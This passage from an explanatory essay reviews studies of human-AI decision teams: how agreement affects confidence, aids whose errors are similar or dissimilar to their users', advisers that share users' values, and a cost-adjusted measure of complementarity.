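Among people who received no feedback on outcomes, medium agreement raised confidence by 0.38 points on a five-point scale compared with low agreement. Feedback removed the effect. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on people who use AI to diagnose their own symptoms, cites earlier experiments in which agreeing advice raised confidence but barely changed people's judgements.

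Some extra confidence is reasonable when an independent AI gives the same answer, as the rise from 70% to 90% shows. A patient who tells a chatbot they think they have migraines and gets the same diagnosis should gain much less confidence. Users can tell these situations apart only if they know what the AI saw before it answered.

### Is a familiar partner easier to use well?

An AI that reasons differently from its users may provide more information they lack, but they might reject its advice. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) tested this trade-off with 901 people. About a third of them first answered 50 questions without help so that the researchers could see which ones people find hard. The tasks were predicting reoffending, predicting speed-dating outcomes and judging whether someone in a photograph was over 21.

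The researchers then created artificial decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. One kind failed on the questions people found hardest, another on the questions they found easiest, and a third at random. The remaining 596 people used one of these aids. They gave a first answer to each question, saw the aid's answer and then gave a final one. On the first 25 questions, they also learned whether they and the aid had been right.

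| | Aid fails where people fail | Aid fails at random | Aid fails where people succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers matching the aid's | 74% | 56% | 43% |
| Opposing advice accepted | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Share of all answers switched to the aid's | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Final answers matching the aid's | 84% | 69% | 58% |

People rated the aid that shared their mistakes as more useful, accurate and predictable than the one that failed where they succeeded. They also accepted a larger share of its objections, but there were fewer of them, so it changed fewer answers overall. People's accuracy rose slightly more with the aid that failed where they succeeded, although the difference was only just significant. Choosing the aid with the higher final agreement would therefore have meant choosing the one that helped slightly less.

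People were more willing to accept a similar aid's advice even when it was bad. The estimates by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues imply that people accepted about 47% of its catches and 34% of its false alarms, compared with about 36% and 12% for the dissimilar aid, which failed where people succeeded. The gap between catches and false alarms is wider for the dissimilar aid, probably because it got questions wrong that most people found easy, so they could see that it was wrong.

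An AI that answers more like its user is safer in one respect. A person who is right 70% of the time and uses the independent AI that is right 80% of the time could end up with anywhere from 56% accuracy, if they choose the wrong answer at every disagreement, to 94%, if they always choose the right one. If the AI copies half of the person's answers, the range narrows to between 63% and 82%. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues make the same point about aids that make human-like errors. An organisation whose staff can't tell good advice from bad might reasonably prefer the narrower range.

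The argument from predictability is weaker, because predictability can mean two things. Knowing when an AI is likely to be wrong is useful, as with the woodpeckers that the AI in Cabrera and colleagues' study confused. But being able to predict an AI's answers doesn't help if they are the same as the user's own. An AI that is wrong on the same questions as its user is especially hard to correct, because the user can't recognise its errors. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured only how predictable people thought the aid was, not whether they could predict its answers better.

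The aids were also deliberately extreme. A real AI's errors will usually overlap partly with people's, so the random aid may be closer to what users encounter.

### Matters of taste and value

Agreement is useful evidence when the task is to match a person's own judgment. If someone asks an AI to choose music they will enjoy, the choice is accurate if they enjoy it. The AI has to choose before it learns their reaction, because repeating a stated preference doesn't show that it can predict new ones. Agreement with someone else is not enough, as when raters in Shi and colleagues' study followed an AI in choosing the chatbot reply that the user had not preferred.

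When people face a dilemma, they may not want an adviser that always recommends what they already favour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement about the decision from agreement about the reasons. A questionnaire measured the values of 121 people, who then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. For example, someone who put friendship above achievement might read about having to choose between a friend's party and preparing for work. One adviser recommended the party because going shows that you care. Another recommended it because going would help your reputation. The third recommended staying home because not overextending yourself is also a way to care for a friend.

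People were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar dilemma. In 40% of cases, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose the one that matched both their decision and their values in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may look for alternatives that respect what they care about.

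The researchers inferred which decision participants favoured from the questionnaire rather than asking them what they would do. Someone who values friendship might still have wanted to stay home, so the adviser with the "opposite" recommendation may sometimes have agreed with them. The study also measured which adviser people preferred, not whether any adviser led to better decisions.

The preference faded when participants considered giving the same advisers new tasks without seeing how they would respond. Choices shifted towards the adviser that matched both the participant's decision and values, but no adviser had a significant lead. Participants refused all three more often as the AI gained more control, from 12% of choices when it would only give advice to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. Agreement about the decision plausibly matters more when an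 AI acts for someone, because they can't reject its decision first, as they could with advice.

### Reliability and cost

An alternative to measuring agreement is to check for complementarity, which means that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues that this is also a poor standard when used alone. It is relative, so a team that is right 55% of the time meets it if its members are right 52% and 53% of the time. An average can hide a group of patients for whom the team does worse. And if the AI makes no mistakes, no team can do better than it, even though a person who always follows it would be perfectly reliable.

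They also object that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, with reference answers, so it can't help a doctor decide whom to believe about the next patient. But a hospital can track agreement from day to day. If a model has matched the radiologists' first answers on 90% of scans for a year and the rate drops to 80% after an update, the hospital has reason to investigate before any outcomes are known. A rise would be harder to interpret, since it could come from better answers or from copying.

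Complementarity also leaves out cost. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory in which an examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree and are both highly accurate. Working through a case together improves the result slightly, but the examiner has to document every step for the court, which delays other cases. They therefore propose subtracting the cost from the gain:

Net gain = (error of the better member − error of the team) − λ × cost

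Here λ is the smallest improvement that the institution would accept for each unit of cost. For example, the team with the independent AI was right on 802 of 1,000 cases, while the AI alone was right on 800. Checking the AI's objections took 19 hours, so each additional right answer took nine and a half hours, plus the time people needed for their first answers. The team achieved complementarity, but few institutions would consider the improvement worth that much time if they were free to let the AI decide.

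Ferrario and colleagues propose keeping complementarity as one of several signs that a team is reliable. They draw on a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient can't check a diagnosis, but can reasonably accept it if the doctor and the AI have a good record together. Other signs are that the method meets the standards of the field and that the hospital trains its staff, monitors errors and tests each software update. Past complementarity counts for more if the gain was large, lasted over time and did not take too many resources.

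This is closer to how a hospital would have to judge a team in practice, but it doesn't settle how much each sign should count. Two regulators could look at the same accuracy record and training programme and disagree about whether the team is reliable. Ferrario and colleagues also accept that institutions may choose different values of λ for the same task. They ask institutions to state and justify the value they use, so that others can see how much a claimed benefit depends on it.
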